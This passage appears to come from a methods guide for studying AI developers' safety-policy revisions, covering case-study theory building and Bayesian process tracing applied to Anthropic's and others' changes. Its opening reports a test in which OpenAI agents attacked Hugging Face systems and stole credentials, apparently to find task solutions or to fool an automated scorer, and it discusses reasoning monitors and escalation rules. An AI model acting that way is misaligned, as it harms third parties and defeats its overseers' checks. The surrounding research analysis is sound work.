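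The two reports differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, often because their tasks were impossible. At OpenAI's request, Wijk and colleagues also considered whether the test contributed, and they point to features of it that include the launch of tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets big enough to run for days. OpenAI chose how many agents to run and for how long, so this account doesn't put all the blame on the benchmark, which other people had created.

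OpenAI's earlier statements provide another check. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) is based on a talk the company gave at a security conference on 5 August. According to this timeline, OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The later report gives the same account and adds that Hugging Face had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. OpenAI's story was therefore consistent over three weeks, but Hugging Face's records would be better confirmation.

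Researchers need to carefully code OpenAI's August plan for preventing another breach, because its "Changes made" section mixes measures already in place with others that OpenAI "is developing" or "will" carry out. For example, OpenAI said it had extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning, with the goal of covering all work in which a model has access to tools. In November, it claimed to monitor every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Before recording the August goal as met, a researcher should establish whether "deployment" includes training and testing, where this incident began.

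The most important change for research on how decisions are made is a new rule on who must act. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they receive a serious alert from this monitoring and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. The alert of 27 June came from a different monitoring tool, but it was real, so under a rule like this staff would have been expected to stop the test. OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert might not have been enough, since staff received one in June and let the test run.

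OpenAI is putting its new escalation rules, including who can pause work or approve a restart, into its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. A researcher who collected only versions of the Framework would therefore miss a substantial change in how the company enforces safety. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee have a role in reviewing the remedies, but it does not report what they concluded or whether they asked for changes.

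Outside investigators could have looked into all of this under broader terms. A commenter on the copy of the joint report on LessWrong, an online forum, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation under "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and argued that legislation should compel it if it wasn't granted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and wants future investigators to ask which training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would work. Those questions are mostly about models. To find out why the test continued after 27 June, investigators would also need the power to question the people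 on call and their managers, as the government's investigators did after Challenger.

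## Building a theory from cases

A researcher can explain one policy revision by piecing it together from drafts, interviews and dated records. A theory should also help us predict something about other revisions, at other companies or next year. *What is the Eisenhardt Method, really?* (Eisenhardt, 2021) defines a theory as a set of concepts, the relationships between them, and arguments for why those relationships hold. By this standard, "Companies weaken their commitments before big launches" would be only a pattern, even if true, because it includes no argument for why this happens.

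### When to start without a hypothesis

Inductive theory building means deriving concepts and explanations from close study of cases instead of starting with a hypothesis. In *Building Theories from Case Study Research* (1989), Kathleen Eisenhardt, a management professor at Stanford, recommended it when little is known about a subject, when existing theories have little evidence behind them, or when they conflict with one another or with common sense.

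Safety policies are a good candidate for building a theory from cases. Outsiders don't know whether revisions follow a usual series of steps, or what those steps are. The existing concepts also fit awkwardly. Meyer and Rowan developed decoupling to explain organisations that adopt the rules their environment expects of them, but Anthropic published its first policy before any law required one or any other developer had one. Vaughan's normalization of deviance describes people drifting away from a standard over years, whereas frontier developers keep rewriting the standard. Either concept may still apply, but a researcher who starts with one of them will be tempted to interpret all the evidence in its terms.

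Induction is the wrong choice when the terms are already clear. To count the changes a company did not announce, a researcher should code the changes against a fixed codebook, as Zhu did.

### Grounded theory

Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed the best-known inductive method, grounded theory, while studying how hospital staff treat dying patients. In *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), they presented it as the discovery of theory from data. Glaser had already described its central procedure, coding and analysing material at the same time, in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (1965).

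The analyst reads the notes one incident at a time and assigns each incident to as many categories as fit. When nurses said of dying patients "He was so young" or "She had a full life", Glaser put these remarks under "social loss", meaning how great a loss the nurse thought the death would be to the patient's family, work or society. The main rule is to compare each new incident with earlier ones in the same category before going on. The comparisons soon showed that nurses rated some patients as greater losses than others and tended to give those patients more care. They also showed that nurses revised their ratings, because they could see a patient's age at once but learned about education and marriage later.

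After three or four incidents in a category, the analyst will have ideas about it that interfere with coding. Glaser's second rule is to stop and write them down in a memo. From then on, the analyst compares new incidents with these ideas and merges categories that have something in common, aiming for a small number of general concepts. Glaser thought social loss might eventually become part of a theory of how professionals ration their services among clients.

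Glaser took some of his categories from the nurses' own speech, such as "composure", and coined others himself, such as "social loss". He noticed that the nurses' terms usually named the behaviour he wanted to explain, while his own usually explained it. Someone studying policy revisions can expect the same. When a developer says it "clarified" a policy, for example, the word describes the change but doesn't explain why the developer made it.

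Grounded theorists choose their next case according to what the emerging theory lacks, which they call theoretical sampling. If a researcher's first three revisions all came shortly before a major model launch, the next case should be a revision with no launch nearby. Grounded theorists stop collecting material for a category at theoretical saturation, the point where new incidents add nothing to it. Glaser stopped coding remarks about age once he had established that nurses started from a patient's age when judging how great a loss the death would be, but he kept watching for exceptions. One was an 85-year-old woman whom the staff considered a great loss because of her "wonderful personality".

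Glaser acknowledged that the method can suggest a theory but not test it, because the analyst chooses cases to suit the theory and stops coding a category once it seems complete. He also did not expect two analysts with the same notes to reach the same theory. In a count like Zhu's, disagreement between coders is a fault to fix, but in grounded theory it is an accepted consequence of looking for new ideas.

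The two founders later fell out over how much structure an analyst should bring to the data. Strauss published *Basics of Qualitative Research* with Juliet Corbin in 1990, and Glaser published a reply subtitled "Emergence vs. Forcing". *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology* describes this split and Glaser's view that Strauss and Corbin had turned the method into something else. A study that claims to use "grounded theory" should therefore specify which version it followed.

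### Eisenhardt's comparison of cases

Eisenhardt borrowed constant comparison and theoretical sampling from Glaser and Strauss, but she wanted theories that other people could test across many organisations. Her method is therefore to compare several cases and treat each as a separate experiment.

The researcher starts with a broad question and perhaps a few concepts that seem likely to matter, but tries not to predict how they are related. The researcher then writes a full account of each case on its own. These accounts can be long, and Eisenhardt cites a 383-page history of Canada's National Film Board. Writing them first lets the researcher see what is peculiar to each case before looking for a common pattern.

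The researcher compares cases only after this. Eisenhardt warns that people jump to conclusions from vivid examples and important interviewees, so she recommends several artificial ways of examining the material. One is to take two cases and list every similarity and difference. In her study of how eight microcomputer companies made strategic decisions, the power of the chief executive dominated her first impressions. Comparing the companies in pairs showed her that the speed of decisions mattered just as much. Another method is to have one researcher read only the interviews and a colleague read only the documents, then see whether they find the same pattern.

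The researcher then checks the proposed relationship against each case. When one doesn't fit, the theory may need to change. Eisenhardt and her colleague Jay Bourgeois had proposed that political alliances among executives were stable, until they found a company with a new executive team whose alliances kept shifting. After seeing the same thing in a second company, they changed the proposition to say that alliances become more stable over time. Averaging across the eight companies could easily have hidden this.

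Eisenhardt suggested that four to ten cases usually work well. Many researchers took this for a rule, and in 2021 she corrected them, explaining that the number depends on the question and the material. She noted that two cases can be enough and that one study used 29. She also accepts studies based only on archives, so researchers can use her method even if AI developers don't give them access.

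A case can also be a single policy revision rather than a whole company. Twelve developers have published safety policies, but Zhu's corpus contains at least 19 revisions. Treating revisions as cases lets researchers compare contrasting cases inside the same organisation, as Eisenhardt recommends, so that differences between organisations can't explain the result. Google DeepMind is a good candidate because its revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 strengthened more commitments than it weakened, while its revision from 2.0 to 3.0 did not. A researcher could ask what changed inside the company between the two revisions.

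### The Gioia method

Denny Gioia worried that researchers would replace people's own understanding of their work with academic terms too early. In the introduction to *A Curated Debate*, a later discussion by Gioia, Schmid and colleagues, he recalls developing his method for years before he, Kevin Corley and Aimee Hamilton described it in a 2013 article.

The method has three layers. The first consists of concepts in the words of the people studied, whom Gioia treats as knowledgeable about what they are doing. Ten interviews can easily produce 50 or more of these first-order concepts. The second layer groups them into themes worded by the researcher, and the third combines the themes into a few broad dimensions. A diagram called the data structure shows all three layers, so readers can trace a dimension back to what somebody said. The diagram only sorts the themes, so the researcher still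 has to work out how they affect one another.

This works well for one organisation studied closely. It can also make a weak analysis look respectable, since almost any set of quotations can be sorted into three columns. Gioia introduced a debate about researchers using such methods as "templates", and Eisenhardt recalls that the "aggressive promotion of data structures and other rigidities" moved her to write. The diagram helps readers check a study, but it does not by itself show that the analysis is sound.

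### From a timeline to a process

These methods produce concepts and relationships, but a theory of the process would also explain how the events of one period led to those of the next. A chronology, such as "Anthropic changed its promise to pause in 2024 and again in 2026", does not explain this.

In a 1999 article, the management scholar Ann Langley compared seven strategies for making sense of such material, from writing a detailed narrative to counting types of event. The most useful one here is temporal bracketing. The researcher divides the timeline into fairly consistent periods separated by clear breaks, then asks how actions in one period changed the conditions in the next.

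Anthropic's promise to pause divides into three periods. From September 2023, the company promised to pause if its safety procedures fell behind. From October 2024, it could rely on interim measures while the third tier of safeguards was unfinished. From February 2026, it promised to delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Perhaps staff relied on interim measures during the middle period, nothing went wrong, and they came to see pausing as unnecessary. Or perhaps the measures mattered little, and the company's leaders changed their minds because competitors were catching up. Both explanations fit the same dates, but the first would have left records of interim measures and how well they worked, and the second discussions of competitors. The delay to Anthropic's next model, which Dario Amodei disclosed in November 2026, also has to stay in the timeline because it doesn't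 fit a simple account of steady retreat.

The choice of periods can create the pattern a researcher finds. These three periods begin when Anthropic published a text, but the thinking behind each text must have changed earlier. A sensible check is to redraw the boundaries around model launches and see whether the explanation still holds. Lerman, Mmbaga and Smith (2022) reviewed 176 articles in *Tracing Ideas From Langley (1999)* to see how researchers had used Langley's ideas. They warn that well-accepted methods can become "mindlessly applied and distorted". Langley herself thought no strategy would produce a theory without a creative leap that nobody can write down as a procedure.

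| | Grounded theory | Eisenhardt | Gioia | Langley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher compares | Incidents | Whole cases | Statements, then themes | Periods or sequences of events |
| Typical material | Anything, including field notes | Several organisations or decisions | Interviews in one organisation | Dated events |
| Result | A few linked categories | Propositions that others can test | Themes and how they affect one another | An account of how one stage leads to the next |
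| Main danger | Analysts differ and nobody can tell who is right | A theory too complicated or too narrow | A neat diagram of weak evidence | Periods that create the pattern |

### A worked example

Companies' published reasons for revising their policies are a convenient place to try this out because anyone can read them. The example below uses Gioia's three layers, then compares companies as Eisenhardt would. It takes four reasons from OpenAI's account of version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), three from Google DeepMind's announcement of version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), and one from Microsoft's February 2026 changelog.

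The table includes only statements that give a reason. It leaves out Meta's changelog entry on replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" because the entry describes the change without explaining it. Most of the companies' statements are closely paraphrased in the first layer, but a full study would keep the exact wording.

| Company | Reason given | Theme | Dimension | Effect on the commitment |
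|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The "low" and "medium" risk levels played no part in its operational work | Experience of using the policy | The company has learned | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Continuous attempts to break its safeguards are a more durable check than safety drills | A better method | The company has learned | Looser on drills |
| OpenAI | Models now improve often, without major training runs, so it needs more automated tests | The technology has changed | Circumstances have changed | Unclear |
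| OpenAI | Another developer may release a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Other people's rules and conduct | Circumstances have changed | Looser |
| Google DeepMind | It had learned lessons from putting earlier versions into practice | Experience of using the policy | The company has learned | None specified |
| Google DeepMind | "Sharpened" definitions pick out the threats that need the strictest treatment | A better method | The company has learned | Looser for AI research, according to Zhu |
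| Google DeepMind | Large-scale use of a model inside the company can also be risky | The technology has changed | Circumstances have changed | Stricter |
| Microsoft | "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Other people's rules and conduct | Circumstances have changed | Looser |

Some of these choices are debatable. Google DeepMind may have extended its reviews to internal use because it had learned more about the danger, which would move that reason to the other dimension. An analyst who kept running into this problem would probably decide that the two dimensions overlap, and redefine them.

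OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use both dimensions. Only OpenAI mentions other developers and only Microsoft mentions the law, but eight reasons are far too few to make much of that. It is more interesting that four of the eight reasons accompany a loosened commitment, and none of those four refers to what the old commitment had cost the company in money, staff time or delay. This suggests a tentative proposition:

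*When a developer publicly explains why it loosened a commitment, it will cite better methods or changed circumstances, and not what the commitment cost it.*

Eisenhardt would ask why this should hold. One plausible explanation is that regulators, journalists and the company's own staff read these accounts. If a company admitted dropping a safeguard because of the cost, these readers would wonder which others it might drop. If this is right, the proposition should apply not only to AI developers but to any organisation that has to explain changes in its voluntary rules to people whose trust it needs.

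The next case should be the one most likely to disprove the proposition. Anthropic's long explanation of version 3.0 of its policy is a good choice, because the new promise depends on the company's lead over its competitors, so the explanation might include how pausing alone would hurt the company. Before reading it, the researcher should decide which statements would count as naming a harm to the company. "We would lose customers" counts. "Less careful developers would set the pace" is a claim about the world, and fits the theme of other people's conduct. "We would lose our influence over safety" is both, and the researcher should write down in advance how to code it. If Anthropic names a harm to itself, the proposition is false as it stands. The researcher could then look for a condition that separates Anthropic from the others, such as the length of the explanation or how much attention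 the revision had attracted. Meta's replacement of "Do not release" would be a sensible case after that, since a company that can release more models has an obvious commercial benefit to mention or leave out.

### A theory of justification

Even if the proposition held for all twelve developers, it would describe only how companies explain revisions in public. The statements are finished explanations rather than records that participants made of the decisions. Lawyers and a communications team probably reviewed them, and companies can choose which of several true reasons to publish.

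Microsoft's stated reason, "regulatory obligations", only partly explains why it switched from discussing improvements every six months to every twelve. California and the European Code of Practice require a yearly review, but neither stops a company from holding discussions more often. These obligations can explain why Microsoft considered twelve months sufficient, but not why it stopped doing more than they required. Perhaps the six-monthly discussions had been useless, or perhaps the staff who ran them had left.

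The published reasons also cover only the changes that companies chose to mention. OpenAI, for example, gave no reason for dropping its promise of continued research and government access to its models, so its reasons might be quite different from any in the table.

To turn this into a theory of decisions, a researcher would need evidence of the discussions before the announcement, such as drafts, meeting notes, or interviews with people who argued for and against the change. They could then code the private reasons in the same way and compare them with the public ones. The proposition would become much more important if cost came up often in private and never in public. If cost hardly came up in private either, its absence from the public reasons would need no special explanation.

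### Frimpong's "ethics suppression"

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and tries to explain their decisions directly. He proposes that competition weakens ethical oversight inside companies even where the formal structures survive, which he calls "ethics suppression". He distinguishes this from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for appearance. He argues that a company's reviewers can lose the power to change anything even when its commitment is sincere.

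This question is useful because a review board that lost influence over several years would look the same from outside, and a researcher who asked only whether the company was sincere would miss the change. The idea isn't very new, though. Frimpong takes Meyer and Rowan's concept of decoupling and adds competition as the cause, so the theory depends heavily on the evidence about competition.

Frimpong defines the concepts before turning to the cases. The paper first sets out five mechanisms by which suppression might happen, such as shorter timelines and ethics teams that can only advise. It then codes documents under five headings that Frimpong says come from the literature, including "competitive pressure", "escalation capacity" (whether people could raise a concern and get action on it) and "governance outcome". Eisenhardt allows researchers to name concepts in advance if they treat them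 as tentative. But she advises against specifying how the concepts are related, whereas Frimpong's framework already has competitive pressure leading to suppression. The table introducing the four companies also lists what each one "illustrates".

One could still say that a theory emerged from the cases if they had led Frimpong to change it, for example by adding or dropping a mechanism. He reports that comparing the framework with the documents refined his understanding, but the paper's findings mostly restate the framework. The main addition, that well-developed governance does not remove the risk of suppression, comes from the Microsoft case, where Frimpong acknowledges that evidence of conflict was "less visible". Under Eisenhardt's method, this case should have been a chance to revise the theory. Microsoft had strong competition, established oversight and little sign of conflict, so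 the oversight may have worked. Frimpong instead takes the case as a sign that suppression may be widespread.

The choice of cases makes the claim about competition hard to assess. Frimpong selected companies that faced strong competition and had documented controversies or disputes, but did not compare them with a company under weak competition or study an earlier period at the same company in the same detail. The four cases could therefore look the same even if competition had no effect and ethics reviewers had little power everywhere.

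The evidence is also too indirect. It includes Google's dismissal of the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the departures of safety researchers from OpenAI, and the crisis over Sam Altman's removal in 2023. These events show serious conflict, but not how often a reviewer's objection had stopped or delayed a product, or whether this became rarer. Frimpong acknowledges that he worked alone, had no interviews or internal records, and found "observable governance patterns rather than definitive accounts of organisational intent". But the paper's central claim is about how much authority reviewers had, and public documents rarely reveal that either.

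A study that wanted to show falling authority would need roughly the following from at least one company:

- A list of every release that reviewers considered over several years, including the uneventful ones.
- What the reviewers asked for in each case, and what happened.
- Who could overrule them, and whether that person had to give reasons.
- A measure of competition that doesn't come from the same disputes, such as the dates of rivals' launches.

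Suppose reviewers asked for changes to ten products a year, and the company agreed to eight of the requests in 2021 and three in 2024. If the requests were comparable, that would be good evidence that the reviewers' influence had declined. But the reviewers might have become more demanding, so someone would have to read the requests to check. Without such records, Frimpong's paper is better read as a framework with four illustrations. It gives other researchers something to test, which is roughly what Frimpong says he wanted.

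*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), a study of OpenAI's public language, is clearer about where its categories came from. It combined codes developed from the documents with codes chosen beforehand, and it separated texts written for the public from those written for academics. It found that talk of safety and risk dominated, without the frameworks and vocabulary of academic and activist ethics. Induction alone would probably not have revealed this, because researchers notice that a term is missing only if they expect it. The study's conclusion is about discourse, which is what its documents record.

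### Objections to induction

Critics say that nobody begins without a theory. Eisenhardt conceded in 1989 that starting without one was impossible, though she thought it worth aiming for, and she has since become more relaxed about building on earlier work. Timmermans and Tavory (2012), in *Theory Construction in Qualitative Research*, go further and describe theory construction as puzzle-solving that draws on existing ideas of what a phenomenon "is a case of". The worked example is open to the same criticism. No company mentioned cost in its documents, so that category came from an expectation that companies care about it.

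An idea's origin matters less than whether the evidence could have overturned it. Vaughan began with a firm hypothesis about NASA's managers and gave it up when the documents contradicted it. Researchers can make this easier to check by writing down what they expect before they start and dating every later change to their categories. Readers should be suspicious if the final theory matches those first expectations. Asking a colleague to argue against the emerging theory throughout the study also helps. Eisenhardt recommends choosing someone who hasn't done any of the fieldwork, since they won't have grown attached to the people or the story.

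Another complaint is that researchers choose dramatic cases. A fired chief executive or an escaped AI agent leaves plenty of records, while a revision nobody argued about leaves few. Extreme cases are worth studying because the process is easier to see in them. But they are a poor guide to how often something happens, and they can make ordinary features look like causes. If a rushed revision led to a scandal, a researcher might blame the rush without noticing that all the others were rushed too. Researchers can correct for this by studying at least one dull revision for each dramatic one, preferably at the same company. Microsoft's change from six months to twelve would be a good dull case, and the people involved may also be more willing to talk about it.

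The most difficult objection for this subject is that there are only a few frontier developers, and they copy one another. Their policies share many parts, staff move between the companies, and the same laws apply to several of them. Three companies using similar words six months after OpenAI promised a "sharper" focus might therefore be one case and two imitations. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out in 1889 that customs shared by neighbouring societies may have spread from a single source.

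Researchers can partly address the problem of companies copying each other's policies by studying the copying itself. They can date the first appearance of each phrase or provision, trace who adopted it next, and ask people at the second company where they got it. Differences between policies then become more informative than similarities. If two companies started from nearly the same text and only one later dropped a clause, imitation doesn't explain the difference, but events inside the companies might.

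Researchers can also reply by looking outside the industry. Eisenhardt describes two researchers who had separately studied film crews and a police SWAT team, realised that both groups handled surprises similarly, and combined their work. Food companies, drug makers and banks have also had to explain why they relaxed voluntary rules, and few of them can have copied their wording from OpenAI. If their published explanations also avoided the subject of cost, they would support the proposition much more strongly than a thirteenth AI developer would.

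## Testing rival explanations of a policy change

When a company revises its safety policy, it usually gives reasons, and its critics usually suggest different ones. A researcher can compare them by process tracing, which means testing explanations of a single event against the evidence each would lead us to expect. *Process Tracing* (2015), edited by the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel, advises researchers to look widely for rival explanations, be equally tough on all of them, and allow for the motives of each source.

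Before weighing the evidence, the researcher specifies the outcome to be explained, then lists the rival explanations and the traces each would have left in drafts, emails, dates and people's memories. Without such a list, almost any document can seem to confirm the explanation the researcher already favored. For example, a memo about competitors is weak evidence that competition caused a revision if the company writes such memos routinely.

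### Four kinds of test

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests of an explanation, based on whether the explanation could still hold if a piece of evidence were missing and whether rival explanations could account for that evidence equally well.

A straw-in-the-wind test gives only weak evidence for or against an explanation. Suppose a company loosens its threshold for cyberattacks in the same month it advertises for cybersecurity salespeople. The advertisement makes a commercial motive a little more likely, but the company might have placed it even if it loosened the threshold for another reason.

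Failing a hoop test rules out an explanation, but passing one gives it little support. California's SB 53 can't explain Anthropic's October 2024 decision to weaken its promise to pause, because the state didn't enact the law until September 2025. The law could have influenced the February 2026 revision, but so could many other earlier events.

Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing one weakens it only slightly. For example, an email in which an executive asks staff to raise a capability threshold so that a model can ship would be strong evidence that the developer changed its policy to allow the release. Few executives would put this request in writing, so failing to find such an email is only weak evidence against that explanation.

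A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Evidence for such a test is rare, but the drafting history of Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research might provide it. Complete tracked changes, with the drafters' comments, could show whether the company cut "can or" to narrow the threshold or to tidy the sentence.

### Weighing evidence with odds

Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, argue in *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022) that researchers should ask how strongly each piece of evidence favours one explanation over another, since evidence doesn't fall neatly into four types. They use Bayes' rule, which for two rival explanations takes this form:

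posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable one explanation seemed than the other before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. With invented probabilities, the four tests look like this:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if the rival is true | Effect on the odds if found | Effect if not found |
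|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | × 1.5 | × 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 40% | × 2.4 | × 0.08 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | × 20 | × 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | × 48 | × 0.05 |

Researchers can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only if each piece adds something new. Three news articles quoting the same interview count as one piece of evidence. The explanations must also be mutually exclusive, because the odds are meaningless if two can both be true.

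### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026. People disagree about how binding that commitment was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an exception that the policy had contained from the start. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened it so that the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

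The revision therefore changed Anthropic's default. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead.

Three explanations of this change are worth comparing:

- **Competition.** Anthropic's leaders changed the policy mainly because keeping the promise threatened the company's position against its rivals.
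- **Learning.** They changed it mainly because running the policy had shown them that the promise was unworkable and was harming their safety work.
- **Law.** They changed it mainly because new laws made a strict voluntary promise risky or unnecessary.

California's SB 53 is a plausible explanation for Anthropic's policy change, but the dates fit it badly. The law lets the state fine a large developer for violating its own published policy, which gives companies a reason to promise less. However, Karnofsky (2026), the employee who led the rewrite, writes in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he first pushed for the change in February 2025, seven months before California enacted the law. Gallagher reports that Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. This gave Anthropic less legal reason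 to rewrite the older policy.

In its announcement, Anthropic counts the new laws among the successes of its original approach, but complains that governments have otherwise moved slowly. It gives three reasons for the rewrite: tests often could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. Anthropic's own explanation therefore includes the absence of stronger law.

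The best evidence for learning is Karnofsky's description of how the old policy worked inside the company. He credits it with one partial success, getting many teams to cooperate on stopping users from extracting help with chemical and biological weapons. The next tier of safeguards would probably have required protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable rulings.

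This account is detailed and includes an uncomfortable admission about the company, but Karnofsky is defending a change he championed. He also made his proposal three months before Anthropic first activated its third tier of safeguards, so most of his experience of preparing for the fourth tier probably came too late to explain why he made it, though it may have persuaded colleagues. He had been advising on the policy since about autumn 2024, and that October Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. Anthropic had therefore learned something before the proposal, though about smaller matters such as the timing of tests.

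Some of the evidence for the competition explanation comes from the same people. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes the same interview, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. The new policy also makes delay depend on Anthropic's lead and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

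Anthropic's announcement is also a counterexample to the proposition, from the earlier comparison of published reasons, that companies do not mention what it would cost them to keep a commitment they loosen. Anthropic wrote that it had met the third tier "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company" and that this might not hold at higher levels, so it did mention a cost to itself, if only a future one.

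Other evidence counts against a purely competitive motive. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, although these cost money too. If Anthropic had wanted only the freedom to keep up with rivals, it could have waited and used the old exception. This evidence is fairly weak, because Anthropic would have been embarrassed to abandon existing safeguards or invoke the exception in public.

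Predictions made before a policy change need different treatment from commentary written after it. Gallagher recounts that in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate limits on returns. They could not have fitted their argument to the later change, so a researcher might give the competition explanation higher prior odds. But an unworkable promise is also inconvenient, so the prediction does not clearly favor competition over unworkability as the explanation. The blogger thezvi thinks that blaming competitive pressure is an oversimplification but "doesn't seem wrong". He is interpreting the same public record, so his opinion adds no new evidence.

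### How far the answer depends on judgement

The table gives an illustrative likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, comparing competition and law with learning. A ratio of 4 means the evidence is four times as likely under that explanation as under learning.

| Evidence | Competition against learning | Law against learning |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky first pushed for the change in February 2025 | 1 | 1/4 |
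| Anthropic already had a separate document for legal compliance | 1 | 1/2 |
| The new promise depends on Anthropic's lead, and Kaplan cited competitors | 4 | 1 |
| Karnofsky describes unreachable targets and distorted risk assessment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and did not wait to use the exception | 2/3 | 1 |
| All five multiplied together | 4/3 | 1/16 |

If the three explanations started out equally probable, competition now has a probability of 56 per cent, learning 42 per cent and law 3 per cent. These figures look much more exact than they are. Another careful reader could easily choose different ratios:

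| Assumption | Competition | Learning | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios as above | 56% | 42% | 3% |
| Karnofsky's account is more reliable (1/5 in both columns), and Kaplan's remark and the new wording fit learning fairly well (2) | 21% | 77% | 2% |
| Anthropic would have given Karnofsky's reasons whatever its motive (1 in both columns), kept its safeguards anyway (1), and Kaplan was frank (6) | 84% | 14% | 2% |
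| Ratios as above, but competition starts three times as probable as each of the others | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Ratios as above, but Anthropic expected new laws early, so the first two rows count for nothing | 47% | 35% | 18% |

The probability that competition explains the change ranges from 21 to 84 per cent, although nobody has disputed the facts. Most of the disagreement is over how far to trust Karnofsky and how to interpret one remark by Kaplan. The case against the legal explanation varies less, but it depends on the dates. The European Union had already passed its AI Act in 2024, so Anthropic's lawyers could have been considering new legal duties before California acted.

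A company's later conduct can also change how probable each explanation is. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports that Amodei considered this substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart. A company that had dropped its promise for fear of rivals seems less likely to delay training than one that had found the promise badly designed. If the delay is two-thirds as likely under competition as under learning, and equally likely under law and learning, then learning becomes the most probable explanation, at 51 per cent against 46 for competition.

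The delay may deserve even less weight, because Anthropic may have had reasons to delay in November that it lacked in February. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had just listed its shares, that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it. Its shares also rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. This fits poorly with Hermle and Leicht's view of investors, but a six-week delay costs far less than the years-long pause that Karnofsky feared, and a share price can move for many reasons in one morning.

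The calculation is most useful for identifying which new record would settle the argument. Here it would be Karnofsky's proposal of February 2025 and the replies to it. We would expect them to contain complaints about tests, thresholds and wasted effort if the change came from learning, and discussion of rivals' models, customers and funding if it came from competition. If a document dealt almost entirely with one set of concerns, it could easily be stronger evidence than all five rows of the table.

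### When several causes acted together

The calculation so far assumes one main cause, but Anthropic's explanation combines several. Competition and learning are also hard to separate in Karnofsky's account. He grants that slowing down might have been a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. So part of what he learned was that the promise did not work among competitors who had not made it.

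The researcher can deal with this by adding a fourth explanation, under which neither competition nor learning would have been enough alone. If it were true, we would expect both Kaplan's remark and Karnofsky's complaints. Suppose the evidence in all five rows, taken together, is four times as likely under this joint explanation as under learning alone. If all four explanations start out equally probable, the joint one ends at 63 per cent, competition alone at 21 and learning alone at 16.

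But combined explanations can fit almost any evidence, so researchers should also test them against predictions that could prove false. This one implies that Anthropic would have kept the promise if its rivals had made the same one, or if the thresholds had been clear and the safeguards achievable. It would be less plausible if a draft showed that leaders had decided to drop the promise before anyone complained about how it worked. A researcher who thinks the joint explanation was tailored to the known facts might also give it half the prior probability of the others, which lowers its posterior probability to 45 per cent.

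It also helps to ask separately why Anthropic changed the policy at all, why it did so in February 2026, and why it chose this replacement. Karnofsky denies that a sudden loss of hope in regulation prompted the revision, saying he had lost that hope some time before. Yet Anthropic lists the political climate as a cause. Both can be right if the lack of regulation had made the promise burdensome for years and something else determined when Anthropic revised it. Karnofsky feared that waiting until the last possible moment would look like a race to the bottom, and thought that moment could come soon. This might explain the timing even if competition explains the decision.

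### Why companies announce weakenings less clearly

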